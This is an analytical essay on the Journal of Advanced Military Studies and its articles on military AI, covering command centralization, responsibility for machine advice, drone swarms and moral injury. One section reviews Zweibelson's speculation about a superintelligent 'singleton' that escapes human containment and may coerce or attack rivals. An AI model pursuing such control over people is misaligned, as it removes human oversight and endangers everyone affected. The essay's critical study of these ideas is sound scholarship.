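# The Journal of Advanced Military Studies on Artificial Intelligence and Warfare

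## The journal, its publisher and its readers

The *Journal of Advanced Military Studies* (JAMS) is a peer-reviewed journal on war, national security and international relations. Marine Corps University Press publishes it twice a year in Quantico, Virginia, and it is free to read. The press belongs to Marine Corps University, which runs much of the professional military education that US Marine Corps officers and enlisted personnel receive during their careers. Since 2020 the journal has published a small body of work on artificial intelligence (AI) in war. Contributors have asked whether automation will displace the judgment of junior commanders, who is responsible for a decision that a machine recommended, and how much of a plan a staff should let software write. Many of them are serving officers who may have to use such systems, which is the main reason to read their work but also a reason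 to treat it with some care.

### Origins

In 2006 the Marine Corps convened a group of military leaders and scholars under General Charles E. Wilhelm to examine its education. After three months the group recommended, among other things, that Marine Corps University have its own publishing house, as the editors recalled in Marine Corps University Press' *Journal of Advanced Military Studies* (2023). The press opened in 2008 and started the journal in 2010 as the *Marine Corps University Journal*, or *MCU Journal*.

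The journal took its present name in Spring 2020. In *Innovation and Future Warfare* (2020), Marine Corps University Press presented the change as a way to mark ten years of publication and to offer "a wider base" for discussion between the armed services and scholars. Three years later the editors also said the new name was "a better tool for acquisition", the publishing term for attracting manuscripts. In 2020 the press also became a separate directorate that reports to the university's president.

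The Marine Corps press is small. AUPresses (2024), the Association of University Presses, counted eight staff there, compared with 18 at the Air Force's press and 55 at the Army's. JAMS shares those eight with the press's other publications. The association's directory entry, AUPresses' *Marine Corps University Press*, lists six journals and 16 titles published in 2025.

Each issue has a theme. Between Spring 2020 and Spring 2026 the press published 13 regular issues and two special ones, on strategic culture (2022) and Arctic security (2025). The regular themes include propaganda, wargaming, natural disasters, the militarization of space and the war in Ukraine. Only one of the 15 issues, "Artificial Intelligence and Disruptive Technologies" (Fall 2025), has AI in its title. The themes announced for 2027 and Spring 2028 are allies and partners, economic warfare, and the law of war. The law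 of war issue would clearly suit articles on autonomous weapons, but AI has been an occasional subject for JAMS and will probably remain one.

### How an article gets in

The editors choose a theme and invite submissions on it. For the Fall 2025 issue, Marine Corps University Press' *Call for Submissions* set a deadline of 31 May 2025 and asked for work on AI, drones, hypersonic missiles, directed-energy weapons and quantum computing. Articles had to be between 4,000 and 10,000 words long, with footnotes. The editors encouraged junior faculty and advanced graduate students to submit. Authors do not have to work for the university, and they pay no fee.

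The journal uses double-anonymous review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. An article needs two favorable reports, according to Marine Corps University Press' *Acquisitions* page. The staff also check every submission for plagiarism with Turnitin. The press director then makes the final decision.

The reviewers come from "internal and external agencies", according to the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies* home page on Marine Corps University Press' website. The phrase could cover a colleague at Quantico, another government office or a civilian university. The reviewers' stated specialties are military history, national security, international relations and social science. The lack of computer science matters for articles on AI, because a military historian who can tell whether an author has misread Clausewitz may still have to take on trust a claim about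 what a language model can do. The editorial board, whose members also serve as subject experts, helps only a little, because just one of its 13 members, Earl J. Catagnus Jr. of Penn State Brandywine, teaches information sciences.

The press also has rules for using AI in its own work. An AI tool cannot be an author, and an author who uses one to write content breaches the plagiarism policy. Authors may use translation tools if they disclose them. Reviewers may not rely on AI alone for their reports, and the staff do not use AI for copyediting or layout. The rules still allow some AI use. In the Spring 2026 issue, the French management scholar Gilles Paché disclosed that he had used AI-based language tools to help refine his English, and Marine Corps University Press (2026) credits the cover image of its annual catalog to AI.

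### The people in charge

The Spring 2026 masthead of the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*, published by Marine Corps University Press, lists three editorial staff: Angela J. Anderson, the director of the press, and manuscript editors Stephani L. Miller and Christopher N. Blaker. It no longer lists Jason Gosnell, who was managing editor as recently as Fall 2025, and it names no successor. The press's staff biographies describe Anderson as an editor and designer who started in publishing in 1992, Miller as a former trade-magazine writer and editor, and Blaker as a former managing editor of *Michigan History* who also writes on the Navy and Marine Corps.

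The staff sometimes turn to a guest with subject knowledge to introduce an issue. Ben Zweibelson, who directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command, introduced the Fall 2025 issue on AI. He also wrote the two articles that open the Spring 2023 issue, so he has had a good deal of influence over how the journal frames the subject.

The advisory board has three members, all with Marine Corps ties:

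- Edward M. Sierra, deputy chief of staff of the university
- Christopher Woodbridge, a retired Marine colonel who edits the *Marine Corps Gazette*
- Jon Sachrison, a retired Marine colonel and chief operating officer of the university's foundation

Below them the masthead lists the directors of four schools, all of them serving Marine colonels: Cornelius D. Hickey (School of Advanced Warfare), Christopher Steele (Expeditionary Warfare School), Andrew M. Kelley (Marine Corps War College) and John G. Lehane (Command and Staff College). The separate editorial board is more mixed, though none of its 13 members lists a foreign institution. Four work for the university and three for civilian universities, and the rest include a retired admiral, a former arms-control ambassador and an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses.

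### The institutional slant

JAMS belongs to a military service, and its editors publish it "on topics of concern to the Marine Corps and the Department of Defense". Two of the four sample questions in their Fall 2025 call were how planners and wargamers can "leverage" AI, and what the Joint Force, meaning the US services acting together, must change to get full use of disruptive technologies. Both take for granted that armed forces will adopt the technology. The editors also sorted foreign states into partners and "adversaries". They invited work on negative effects and on ethics, so an author could have argued that some of these weapons should not be built, though the editors did not prompt anyone to do so.

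Authors are formally free to express their own views, and every issue carries a disclaimer that these are theirs alone and may not reflect those of the university, the Marine Corps or the government. The press also claims the right to publish controversial work if evidence supports it, and to resist pressure from administrators and officials. However, its director reports to the university's president, Brigadier General Matthew Tracy.

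Authors have used that freedom to criticize the institution. In Spring 2023, Glen Segell faulted *Force Design 2030*, a plan by the Commandant, the Marine Corps' top officer, to reshape the service, for leaving Africa out of its threat analysis. In the same issue, Zweibelson complained that the Department of Defense excels at fielding prototypes but neglects the deeper debate about how they change war. Ben Connable, introducing the Spring 2026 issue, wrote that the whole Joint Force "has been ducking the hard work" of understanding why people fight. All three want the American military to think harder about its job, but they do not question its purpose.

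The contributor lists are another kind of evidence. The table counts article authors, excluding those who wrote only reviews, in the Spring 2023, Fall 2025 and, for comparison, Spring 2026 issues of Marine Corps University Press's *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*.

| Issue | Articles | Authors | With a serving rank | Serving US Marines | With a doctorate after the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
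| Spring 2023, next generation of warfare | 12 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Fall 2025, AI and disruptive technologies | 9 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Spring 2026, will to fight | 11 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

Only one of the 42 authors in the three issues is a serving Marine: Major Gavin Holtz, in the Fall 2025 issue on AI. That issue has the highest share of serving military authors, at more than half. They are three Americans (one each from the Army, Navy and Marine Corps), an Italian Army major, and two officers, Jani Liikola and Petteri Blomvall, whose ranks appear without a country. The two serving military authors in Spring 2023 were an Italian Army lieutenant colonel and a US Air Force master sergeant.

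The AI issue's contributors also have fewer formal academic qualifications than those in the other issues, which fits a call for submissions aimed at junior scholars. At least one contributor, Major John Bolen, was a student at the Army's staff college when his article appeared.

These counts are rough. The contents pages list ranks and degrees but not employers, so they don't distinguish professors at military colleges from those at civilian universities, and they show nationality only for authors whose military service is listed. Zweibelson is listed only as a "PhD", although he is a retired Army infantry officer who works for a military command. Counting ranks therefore gives a minimum for the military share. Counting degrees can also undercount academics, since Paché, a tenured professor, has none after his name.

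The editors of JAMS set questions from the standpoint of the US military, and in the AI issue mostly officers answered them. A count of authors does not show how the editors choose papers, however. To show that JAMS favors one view of military AI, a critic would need the rejected manuscripts and the reviewers' reports, which journals of this kind keep private.

### Readers

The journal's most immediate readers are the faculty, staff and students of Marine Corps University's schools, whom the press names in its catalog as people it exists to serve. Print subscriptions are free, and the press also supplies its publications free to research libraries. The Federal Depository Library Program, which distributes US government publications to libraries around the country, maintains a permanent link to the journal's page at Marine Corps University Press.

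JAMS is also on the Commandant's Professional Reading List (CPRL), which is issued for all Marines. The Marine Corps Association's *CPRL* page shows 17 periodicals on the list, three of them from the university's own press. In the U.S. Marine Corps' *Update to the Commandant's Professional Reading List for Fiscal Year 26* (2025), the Commandant, General Eric M. Smith, told Marines that they should aim to finish at least five titles a year from the list, but he described the periodicals only as "highly encouraged". Being on the list does not mean that any school assigns the journal in a course.

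The web version of Zweibelson's *From the Editors* (2025), the introduction to the AI issue, has an audiobook link. The audio may leave out some material, since Marine Corps University Press says on its *Audiobooks by MCUP* page, which covers its books, that it cuts footnotes, illustrations and supplementary text. The university's Krulak Center, which works on innovation and future warfare, has also presented work from the journal on its podcast, *BruteCast*. In one episode, Sebastian Bae and Ian Brown discussed their 2021 JAMS article on wargaming in the Marine Corps. Bae now sits on the press's editorial board.

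It is unclear how many people the journal reaches, and its home page and masthead give no circulation or download figures. Researcher.Life's *Journal of Advanced Military Studies Journal Specifications*, an undated entry on a site for authors choosing a journal, reports a CiteScore of 0.1, or roughly one citation for every ten items over a four-year window. It puts the h-index at 2, meaning that at least two articles have two or more citations each, but fewer than three have three or more. By this count, scholars mostly ignore JAMS. But an officer who reads an article before a seminar leaves no citation, so the figures are a poor measure of the audience the press cares about most.

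### The planning vocabulary

JAMS authors who write about AI assume a reader who knows how a military staff works. Much of their argument depends on the military decision-making process (MDMP), the seven-step method a US Army staff uses to turn a mission into an order. The Marine Corps has a similar six-step process. To illustrate the Army's steps, suppose a brigade orders one of its battalions, a unit of several hundred soldiers, to seize a bridge by dawn.

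1. Receipt of mission: the battalion staff receives the order, gathers maps and reports, and works out how much time it has to plan.
2. Mission analysis: the staff studies the ground, the enemy and its own strength, and states exactly what the battalion must do and why.
3. Course of action development: the staff drafts at least two ways to do it, say an attack straight down the road behind smoke, or a night crossing at a ford upstream and an attack from the flank.
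4. Course of action analysis: the staff wargames each plan move by move, with one officer playing the enemy, and discovers that an enemy reserve could reach the ford in 40 minutes.
5. Course of action comparison: the staff scores the plans against criteria such as speed, risk and simplicity.
6. Course of action approval: the commander picks the ford.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition: the staff writes the order, sends it to the companies and hands the plan to the people who will run the fight.

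A course of action (COA) is one possible plan for a mission, which staff compare with others. Four of the seven steps deal only with COAs, and they take up a lot of staff time, which makes them a natural target for automation.

Under mission command, the commander's order states the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. JAMS authors also use the German term, *Auftragstaktik*. For example, if the captain of the lead company finds the ford flooded, she looks for another way across without waiting for new instructions, because she knows that the brigade needs the bridge by dawn.

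The OODA loop describes the same fight as a race. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel whose ideas helped shape the maneuver-warfare doctrine the Marine Corps adopted in 1989, held that each side repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. The captain sees headlights, works out that the enemy reserve is making for the ford, decides to block the track and sends a platoon. The enemy commander is going through the same cycle, and whoever completes it faster leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already changed.

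In human-machine teaming, people and AI systems share a military task. This can happen at almost any point in this story. Software on a drone might detect the headlights before the captain sees them. At headquarters, a language model might draft a third course of action while the staff debates the first two. An officer would then have to decide how closely to check the draft, with dawn a few hours away.

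## From automated command to responsibility for machine advice, 2020 to 2023

An officer who checks a machine's draft still makes the decision, but between 2020 and 2023 JAMS published several arguments that this might change. Lieutenant Colonel Rosario Simonetti and Paolo Tripodi feared that decisions would move up to political leaders. Ben Zweibelson thought they might pass to machines altogether. In a second article, Tripodi and Lieutenant Colonel Alessandro Nalin asked who should be responsible for a decision made on a machine's advice. Tripodi teaches ethics and leadership at Marine Corps University, and both of his coauthors are Italian Army officers who studied there.

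### Decisions move up the chain

*Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) starts with the German army. In the nineteenth century, battlefields grew too large for one commander to direct in detail, so the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke helped develop mission command. When the 7th Panzer Division invaded France in 1940, it still had wide freedom to choose its own moves, and its superiors lacked the technology to control it closely even if they had wanted to.

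During the 1st Marine Division's march into Iraq in 2003, networks let the entire chain of command watch from afar, and the division's commander kept his autonomy only because his superiors chose to leave it to him. In Afghanistan, superiors often kept decisions for themselves. In many cases the theater commander, who ran the whole campaign, had to approve a target for a squad or platoon. Simonetti and Tripodi write that such a network can turn a commander from a coach into a chess player, who controls every move.

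They then extend the trend to AI:

1. Automation speeds up three parts of the OODA loop: observing, orienting and acting. Deciding still takes a human.
2. In a "flash war", which leaves very little time to react, states may prefer to concentrate that human decision at the top.
3. Leaders at the top will have an AI adviser that can process more information than any staff. They may treat it as an all-seeing oracle, feel more capable than their experience warrants, and stop listening to the officers whose job is to advise them.
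4. Autonomous weapons put fewer of a country's own troops at risk, so using force looks cheap at home.
5. An enemy with similar machines could strike before anyone had time to respond. A leader may therefore want to attack first, either to forestall an imminent blow (preemptive war) or to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later (preventive war).

Simonetti and Tripodi also point out that the oracle would not be neutral, because its training data can carry human biases. As a remedy, they propose keeping experienced senior officers between the machine and the politician.

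### Does speed centralize command?

The second step is the weakest. Simonetti and Tripodi make a good case that visibility tempts senior commanders to meddle, but their own history counts against the claim that speed does too. Moltke delegated because war had become faster and more spread out. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the network let headquarters interfere, and the pace of the fighting had little to do with it. Speed alone is a reason to leave the decision with whoever is closest, because a fast battle does not allow time to ask headquarters.

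Other writers had noticed the effect of visibility. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) said that a taste for technology and better awareness at higher headquarters were both pushing the Army toward control. *Decentralized Decision Making*, a Marine Corps Association essay, criticizes the fact that colonels now make targeting decisions that captains should make. It predicts that future combat will force those decisions back down to battalions, companies and sometimes squads.

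*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in the *Defence Horizon Journal* that cites Simonetti and Tripodi, makes the strongest case against them. AI gives a general a fuller picture of the battle, but software small enough to run on a drone or a radio can also give a platoon its own analysis when the enemy has jammed its link to headquarters. Whether an army centralizes then depends mostly on its command culture. *From Tools to Teammates*, an Australian Army paper based on interviews with serving officers, also stresses soldiers' choices about how to use the machines.

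Simonetti and Tripodi partly concede the point, since they expect autonomous systems to control tactical actions themselves when battlefield information is degraded. The *Defence Horizon Journal* article suggests that Western armies' long tradition of delegating leaves them well placed to use AI to empower subordinates, but armies with that same tradition sent targeting decisions up the chain of command in Afghanistan.

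Some fast decisions may also be better centralized. James Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex organizations. Perrow argued that complexity calls for decentralized responses, but that when one failure quickly triggers the next, someone at the center may have to stop the chain. This plausibly applies to missile defense between nuclear powers, but not to a platoon looking for a way across a river.

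Johnson also doubts that junior leaders could take on all the responsibility. The Marine general Charles Krulak coined the term "strategic corporal" for a junior leader whose choices have strategic consequences. With AI, Johnson argues, that corporal would also have to judge under fire whether a prediction is reliable and when an algorithm needs adjusting. The opposite danger is the "tactical general" who directs small fights from a screen.

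Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, offer a more useful starting point than either fear. They object that mission command begins with a bias toward decentralization and gives officers no way to work out who should have control. They consider understanding of the situation the scarcest thing in command. It would make sense to give control to whoever has that understanding, but AI does not always improve the same person's understanding the most. For example, headquarters staff with satellite feeds may know more about the enemy reserve, while a captain at a river crossing knows more about the conditions there.

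The evidence since 2020 is mixed. The French Army reported in 2023 that centralizing digital tools can slow or discourage subordinates' initiative, much as Simonetti and Tripodi feared. In Ukraine, however, some decisions moved down, past the junior commander to the weapon itself. Ingvild Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight. The worry about preventive war is still plausible, but neither Simonetti and Tripodi nor these critics name a leader who attacked because a machine made the likely losses look small.

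### Zweibelson's singleton

Zweibelson (2023) looked much further ahead in *The Singleton Paradox*, which takes its main term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A singleton is a single authority that makes the decisions at the highest level of human organization and can solve all major problems of global coordination. In principle it could be a world government, but no empire or ideology has ever achieved this, so Zweibelson turned to superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. A network of very capable machines would not count as a singleton if its members could still act independently.

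The sequel, *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023), describes how people might lose their place in military decisions. The title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound to a computer like slow whale song. Zweibelson describes four positions:

- **In the loop:** a person makes the decision with a machine's help, as when a drone operator decides whether to fire.
- **On the loop:** the machine acts and a person supervises. A defense system might shoot down rockets on its own but wait for a human decision if it detects an aircraft.
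- **Behind the loop:** the machine acts too fast for anyone to follow, and people can only react. Most writers call this "out of the loop".
- **Under the loop:** a singleton, or a group of radically enhanced humans, makes every important decision for everyone else.

He also sorts people by whether they understand what the machines are doing and whether they accept it. Success in battle makes soldiers more willing to rely on AI, and as the systems improve, those soldiers understand less of what they are approving. A commander can keep the formal right to reject a machine's advice long after losing the knowledge needed to use that right. This is the most useful idea in the two articles because it applies even to ordinary software.

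Zweibelson's claim that war itself could end depends largely on his definition of war as a human invention, organized violence that people use for political and social ends. If a singleton settled every dispute, people would have no reason to fight. If machines fought for purposes that humans could not grasp, the violence would no longer be war as anyone has known it. He imagines the United States, Israel and China all close to building a singleton. The first machine to succeed either persuades the others to give up or starts a nuclear war to stop them. Other possible endings include permanent peace, human extinction, and comfortable captivity that people cannot perceive.

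The solid part of this is an argument about competition, which does not depend on superintelligence. If one side waits for a human to approve each shot and the other does not, the first may lose, so both have a reason to loosen control even if neither wants to. In a passage Zweibelson quotes, Benjamin Jensen, an AI researcher on the university's faculty, and two coauthors had already warned that the speed of integrated AI could detach human agency from warfare.

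The rest is speculation, and Zweibelson is fairly open about that, calling the sequel a "thought piece" and its chart of human attitudes "largely hypothetical". But he is sometimes more confident than his reasoning allows. He argues that no lesser mind could build a prison for a superintelligence, which is close to true by definition and doesn't tell us how capable any actual machine will be. He holds that a singleton's thinking would be incomprehensible, yet predicts that it would probably try to stop its rivals. In the first article he writes that humanity has no record of preventing a technological calamity of this kind, but in the second he credits antinuclear movements with inspiring many countries to forgo nuclear weapons.

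He also gives much weight to a 1903 *New York Times* article that said the airplane was millions of years away, a few weeks before the Wright brothers flew. One mistaken forecast that an invention was far off is not evidence that another is coming. In *Hyperwar*, the defense analyst Paul Scharre draws a more cautious lesson from the same history. Ten years after that first flight, armies used airplanes mainly for reconnaissance and nothing hinted at the bomber fleets to come, so he thinks anyone predicting AI's effect on war should be humble. Scharre also writes of a "singularity" in warfare, but he means only that battle could become too fast for humans to keep up, which is roughly Zweibelson's third position without the singleton.

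Johnson's article, published the year before Zweibelson's, contains the best objection to the whole progression. Johnson argues that Boyd's OODA loop depends most on orientation, the use of culture, experience and judgment to make sense of what one sees. Machines learn from past data, but enemies change the rules, and nobody has data on a nuclear war between two armed states. More AI would therefore make human judgment more important. Part of this argument is dated because Johnson was describing systems trained for narrow tasks, and today's general-purpose models cope much better with new situations. His questions about purpose have held up better, since no amount of data settles which national interests are worth soldiers' lives. Zweibelson could reply that leaders might hand such questions to a machine even if it answers them badly.

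AI has advanced faster than Zweibelson expected in 2023. His articles that year put general AI, meaning a system that matches people across the full range of tasks, decades away if it was possible at all. He expected humans to dominate battlefield decisions for another decade or two, and placed the rise of a singleton or its transhuman equivalent at around 2075 to 2100. By February 2026, in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, he expected AI that exceeds human cognitive ability within "the next decade or less". This faster progress makes his account of commanders who approve what they no longer understand more pressing, but it is not evidence that a single machine will end up in charge.

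### Who answers for bad advice?

Ordinary software, not only a singleton, can give a commander bad advice. Nalin and Tripodi (2023) open *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process* with a loitering munition on its way to destroy a radar station. At the last moment, a family drives past. The weapon cannot weigh alternatives, so it may attack anyway.

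Nalin and Tripodi follow the ethicist Ross Bellaby in linking responsibility to the power to decide. When a pilot flies a drone by remote control, the pilot or the chain of command answers for a wrongful strike. When software makes the decision, it can't stand trial. Its developers can say that they wrote the code long before and knew nothing about the victims, and the commanders can say that they couldn't stop the weapon after launching it. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. Nalin and Tripodi would generally hold the chain of command responsible, unless the technology failed in a clearly unpredictable way.

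To make that workable, they propose a catalog of AI systems that would state which missions each system suits and under what conditions, such as how urgent the decision is and how much information it involves. The ratings would combine technical performance, the system's ability to handle ethical choices, and people's willingness to accept its decisions. Satellite navigation does well on all three because it calculates routes correctly, rarely raises a moral problem, and is familiar to everyone. The paper leaves quantifying these factors to future studies.

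Suppose the battalion attacking the bridge has one of the catalog's programs for choosing targets at short notice. At three in the morning, the program recommends shelling a farmhouse that it identifies as the enemy reserve's command post. The commander agrees. But the enemy left the day before, and the shells kill a family.

If the catalog listed the program only for planning routes, the commander picked the wrong tool and is responsible. If it was the right tool and an inquiry traces the error to careless developers, at least some of the blame presumably shifts to them. If the inquiry finds nobody at fault, Nalin and Tripodi would treat the strike like a human decision made in good faith, and people would have to accept that the outcome was unpredictable.

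If a patrol had reported children at the farm an hour earlier, and the commander, reassured by the program, had never read the report, he would plainly deserve blame. Yet the catalog gives no ground for blaming him, because he used the approved tool. Nalin and Tripodi would probably agree that he is to blame, since they insist that leaders remain accountable when AI supports their decisions. But their detailed rules cover the choice of a tool and leave out how a commander should treat its advice. They need a further rule about what he could reasonably have checked in the time he had.

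That omission matters because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Johnson cites studies in which people deferred to machines more as their tasks became more stressful, demanding and rushed. Nalin and Tripodi want commanders to rely on AI particularly when time is short and there is too much data, which is when commanders are least likely to question it. An official listing could make this worse by giving a tired officer a good excuse not to check the AI's answer.

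The article's test for trusting a machine is also too strict for most staff work. According to the article, people could safely rely on AI when they see its worst performance as better than a human's best. This test is meant for situations like missile defense, where a rough answer in time is better than a perfect one that comes too late. A program that helps a staff compare plans over several hours would almost never pass, and staffs will use such programs anyway.

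*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) gives the strongest answer to the idea that sometimes nobody is to blame. Filler draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's work on "dirty hands", in which a leader who uses violence to prevent a greater evil still bears a moral burden for it. That burden should stay with the people who decide when and how to use force. In the farmhouse case, an inquiry might clear the commander of negligence, but he would still bear the burden of having ordered the strike. This seems right, and it doesn't require punishing him for an error he could not have foreseen.

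Filler adds that commanders can also dirty their hands by refusing to use AI that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm. Nalin and Tripodi's catalog similarly holds commanders responsible for the consequences of deliberately avoiding the appropriate system. An officer who switches off a reliable targeting program and shells the wrong house on a guess has no better defense than one who blindly obeys a bad program.

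The sources disagree more sharply over why people forgive human errors more easily than machine errors. Nalin and Tripodi treat this mainly as a cultural obstacle, which familiarity may reduce. The *Defence Horizon Journal* article also treats it as a legitimate demand on the state, because a court can convict a commander but not a robot. If so, a person would still have to answer for the machines even after people got used to them.

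Nalin and Tripodi were right that AI would enter military decision-making. The *Defence Horizon Journal* article, which cites sources as late as April 2025, describes language models already helping with intelligence and campaign planning at higher headquarters. Their catalog suits these models less well, because they designed it for narrow systems that each do one job. A single language model might estimate when the enemy reserve will reach the ford, pick out the farmhouse and draft the order to shell it, so an army would have to approve the model separately for each task.

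## The Fall 2025 issue: swarms, conscience and strategy

In 2025 the editors devoted a whole issue to AI, which JAMS had previously covered only in individual articles. Besides the questions on planning and the Joint Force, the call for submissions from Marine Corps University Press included questions about AI in disinformation and the effects of quantum computing on encryption and space operations. The editors also invited work on the spread of disruptive weapons to nonstate groups.

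The Fall 2025 issue of the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*, titled *Artificial Intelligence and Disruptive Technologies*, has nine articles and a review essay. Five of the articles are largely about AI. The other four deal with space, cyber deterrence, strategy toward China and speculative weapons. No article is mainly about disinformation or quantum computing, although the web summary lists quantum computing among the issue's subjects.

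### Zweibelson's three groups

Ben Zweibelson's editorial, *From the Editors*, sorts the articles by how far their authors would depart from existing military thought. He places four in the group that accepts that technology is disrupting war and works out the consequences. Major John Bolen wants to fight with massed drones, and Lieutenant Commander Jonathan Alexander asks how autonomous weapons will affect the consciences of the people who use them. Ameema Khalid, a graduate researcher in Islamabad, argues that American and Chinese military activity in space makes miscalculation more likely, and calls for binding treaties. Paul Eisenmann, a junior officer in Germany's cyber command, argues that legal oversight and the need for proof make it harder for the United States, Britain and Germany to deter cyberattacks.

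Zweibelson reads three articles as defenses of established principles. Major Vincenzo Gallitelli draws on Clausewitz to argue that AI should not replace human planners, Major Gavin Holtz combines older theories of strategy, and Ehsan Ejazi and Mahsa Ahmadyan write about proxy wars, in which a state fights through someone else's forces. Lieutenant Colonel Jani Liikola and Commander Petteri Blomvall, two Finnish Border Guard officers, and A.S.M. Ahsan Uddin look furthest ahead. Liikola and Blomvall would let teams of AI programs share in planning, and Uddin surveys antimatter missiles, bombardment from orbit and antigravity propulsion.

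Zweibelson's sorting is loose. Bolen's plan is the most radical proposal for a weapon that uses AI, yet he bases it on cavalry raids and Soviet doctrine. Zweibelson places Khalid among those who embrace disruption, but Khalid mostly wants law to restrain it.

### A regiment of a thousand drones

Bolen's *Achtung—Swarm!* takes its title from Heinz Guderian's 1937 book on tank warfare. In the First World War, armies spread tanks and aircraft thinly and used them mainly to support other forces. Between the wars, Guderian and others worked out how to mass them to break a whole defensive system. Bolen thinks armies now use drones much as they used tanks and aircraft in the First World War, and he proposes a "swarm maneuver group" that would mass them. His main concern is China, whose long-range missiles and sensors might hold American forces off until it had seized what it wanted.

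A land regiment would have 1,012 drones, all aircraft. A coastal regiment would have 728, including boats and submersibles. Three regiments make a division and three divisions a corps, so a land corps would have just over 9,000 drones. The main firepower would come from groups of 100 cheap drones that destroy themselves on impact. More expensive drones would scout, jam radars, relay messages or carry antiradar missiles. Bolen also wants drones that attach themselves to enemy satellites and push them out of orbit, and others that send pro-American messages to people's phones to incite resistance.

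The regiment would fly in scattered columns, changing direction to hide its target, then come together, attack from several sides and scatter again. On a raid it would avoid strong defenses and strike headquarters, depots and power plants. In a saturation attack it would strike a defended target such as an airfield, partly to make the enemy use up missiles. During an airborne or amphibious landing it would shield the transports by ramming incoming missiles and aircraft, then guard the troops on the ground.

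Bolen models the raid partly on one led by Colonel Benjamin Grierson, who took 1,700 Union cavalry through Mississippi for 16 days in 1863 and drew Confederate troops away while Ulysses S. Grant crossed the river. Grierson's men could feed themselves and their horses from the farms they passed. Drones can't resupply themselves that way, so Bolen suggests hydrogen fuel cells, solar power, battery swaps in flight and 3D printing of replacements near the front. He concedes that current drones fall short of what the raid would require.

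The regiment also has to keep working when the enemy jams it. Drones without satellite navigation would steer by terrain, stars or stored coordinates, and a jammed drone would either follow its algorithms or make a final attack. The swarm would then be hard for its own side to stop, because the jamming might also block an order to break off. Bolen relies on speed and dispersion to protect the drones from missiles and guns, and he concludes that "the drone will always get through." Stanley Baldwin said the same of the bomber in 1932, and by 1940 British radar and fighters had made the claim largely untrue.

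His examples are also much smaller than his proposal. Ukraine attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in 2022 with 16 drones and lost them all. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has experimented with swarms of up to 250. In a RAND wargame, 500 drones over the Taiwan Strait helped the defenders destroy more than 70 percent of a Chinese fleet, but those drones were scouts that guided antiship missiles. They also flew at 30,000 feet to reduce the effect of jamming. The wargamers expected jamming to work better against drones that flew lower or over land, where Bolen's regiment would have to fly its drones.

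The autonomy in Bolen's plan needs more debate than he gives it. Inside a "reconnaissance strike zone," an area that commanders mark out in advance, drones would choose and attack targets without human approval. Bolen takes the idea from Azerbaijan's 2020 war with Armenia. He accepts that national leaders would have to authorize this, and that software for telling friend from enemy must improve, especially near civilians. But he also wants swarms near the enemy to take off without human approval if they detect a first strike, and to start planned operations either when a person approves or when events meet preset criteria. A faulty sensor could then start a war between nuclear powers, and Bolen does not discuss false alarms. Simonetti and Tripodi feared that an AI adviser would tempt a leader to strike first, but under Bolen's preset criteria the leader might not be involved in the decision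 at all.

### Moral enmeshment

The weapons in Bolen's zones would attack without a person approving each strike. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander, a Navy chaplain and former Army infantry officer, asks what such weapons do to the people who launch them. The centaur is Paul Scharre's image for a person teamed with a machine. Alexander thinks some soldiers will feel guilty even when they don't pull the trigger, though many writers assume they will escape the guilt or grow numb to the killing. He attributes this guilt to "moral enmeshment," in which a person becomes so bound up with an autonomous weapon that they feel morally responsible for what it does on its own. The result could be moral injury, which is damage to conscience from doing, seeing or failing to prevent something one believes to be wrong. It is marked by guilt and shame, whereas post-traumatic stress disorder centers on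 fear.

Alexander starts with the French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that people and their tools act together as a "collective." A Marine cannot control a bullet once it has left the rifle, but still feels responsible for where it lands. Alexander then discusses soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who named their bomb-disposal robots, held something like funerals for some that were destroyed, and occasionally risked their lives to protect them. His last argument comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would think something was wrong with the driver if he felt nothing.

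The evidence from the bomb-disposal robots is weaker than it looks because people steered them by remote control. Alexander quotes Victoria Groom and colleagues, who write that operators may feel a remotely controlled robot is part of themselves but respond to an autonomous one much as they would to another person. An operator who sees an autonomous robot as something like another person might blame it instead of herself.

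Suppose an infantry squad sends an autonomous robot ahead of it into a village, a use similar to one Alexander imagines. A farmer steps out of a doorway with a hoe on his shoulder. The robot classifies the hoe as a rifle and fires within half a second. The sergeant who switched the robot on sees everything on her screen but can't stop it in time.

Alexander would expect the sergeant to be at risk of moral injury, and he is probably right. Williams's driver could not have prevented the death either, and he feels terrible without being to blame. The philosopher David Sussman, whom Alexander also quotes, thinks other people should excuse him. So we could not tell from the sergeant's guilt whether she had done wrong. Alexander sometimes blurs the difference between feeling guilty and having done wrong, as when he writes that the Marine with the rifle "retains moral agency" after the shot. Unlike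 the sergeant, who never chose the farmer, the Marine chose to fire at someone.

She did choose to switch the robot on in a village. If she had doubts and went ahead, ordinary guilt explains her distress without enmeshment. If a superior overrode her objections, the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay's definition of moral injury as a betrayal of what's right by someone in authority fits better. Alexander quotes that definition but does not apply it here. Or her distress may come from having had no say at all, a possibility Alexander raises briefly.

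Researchers could test these explanations against each other by comparing operators who can veto a shot with operators who cannot. If fault causes the distress, operators without a veto should suffer less. If powerlessness causes it, they should suffer more, and if enmeshment causes it, the veto should make little difference.

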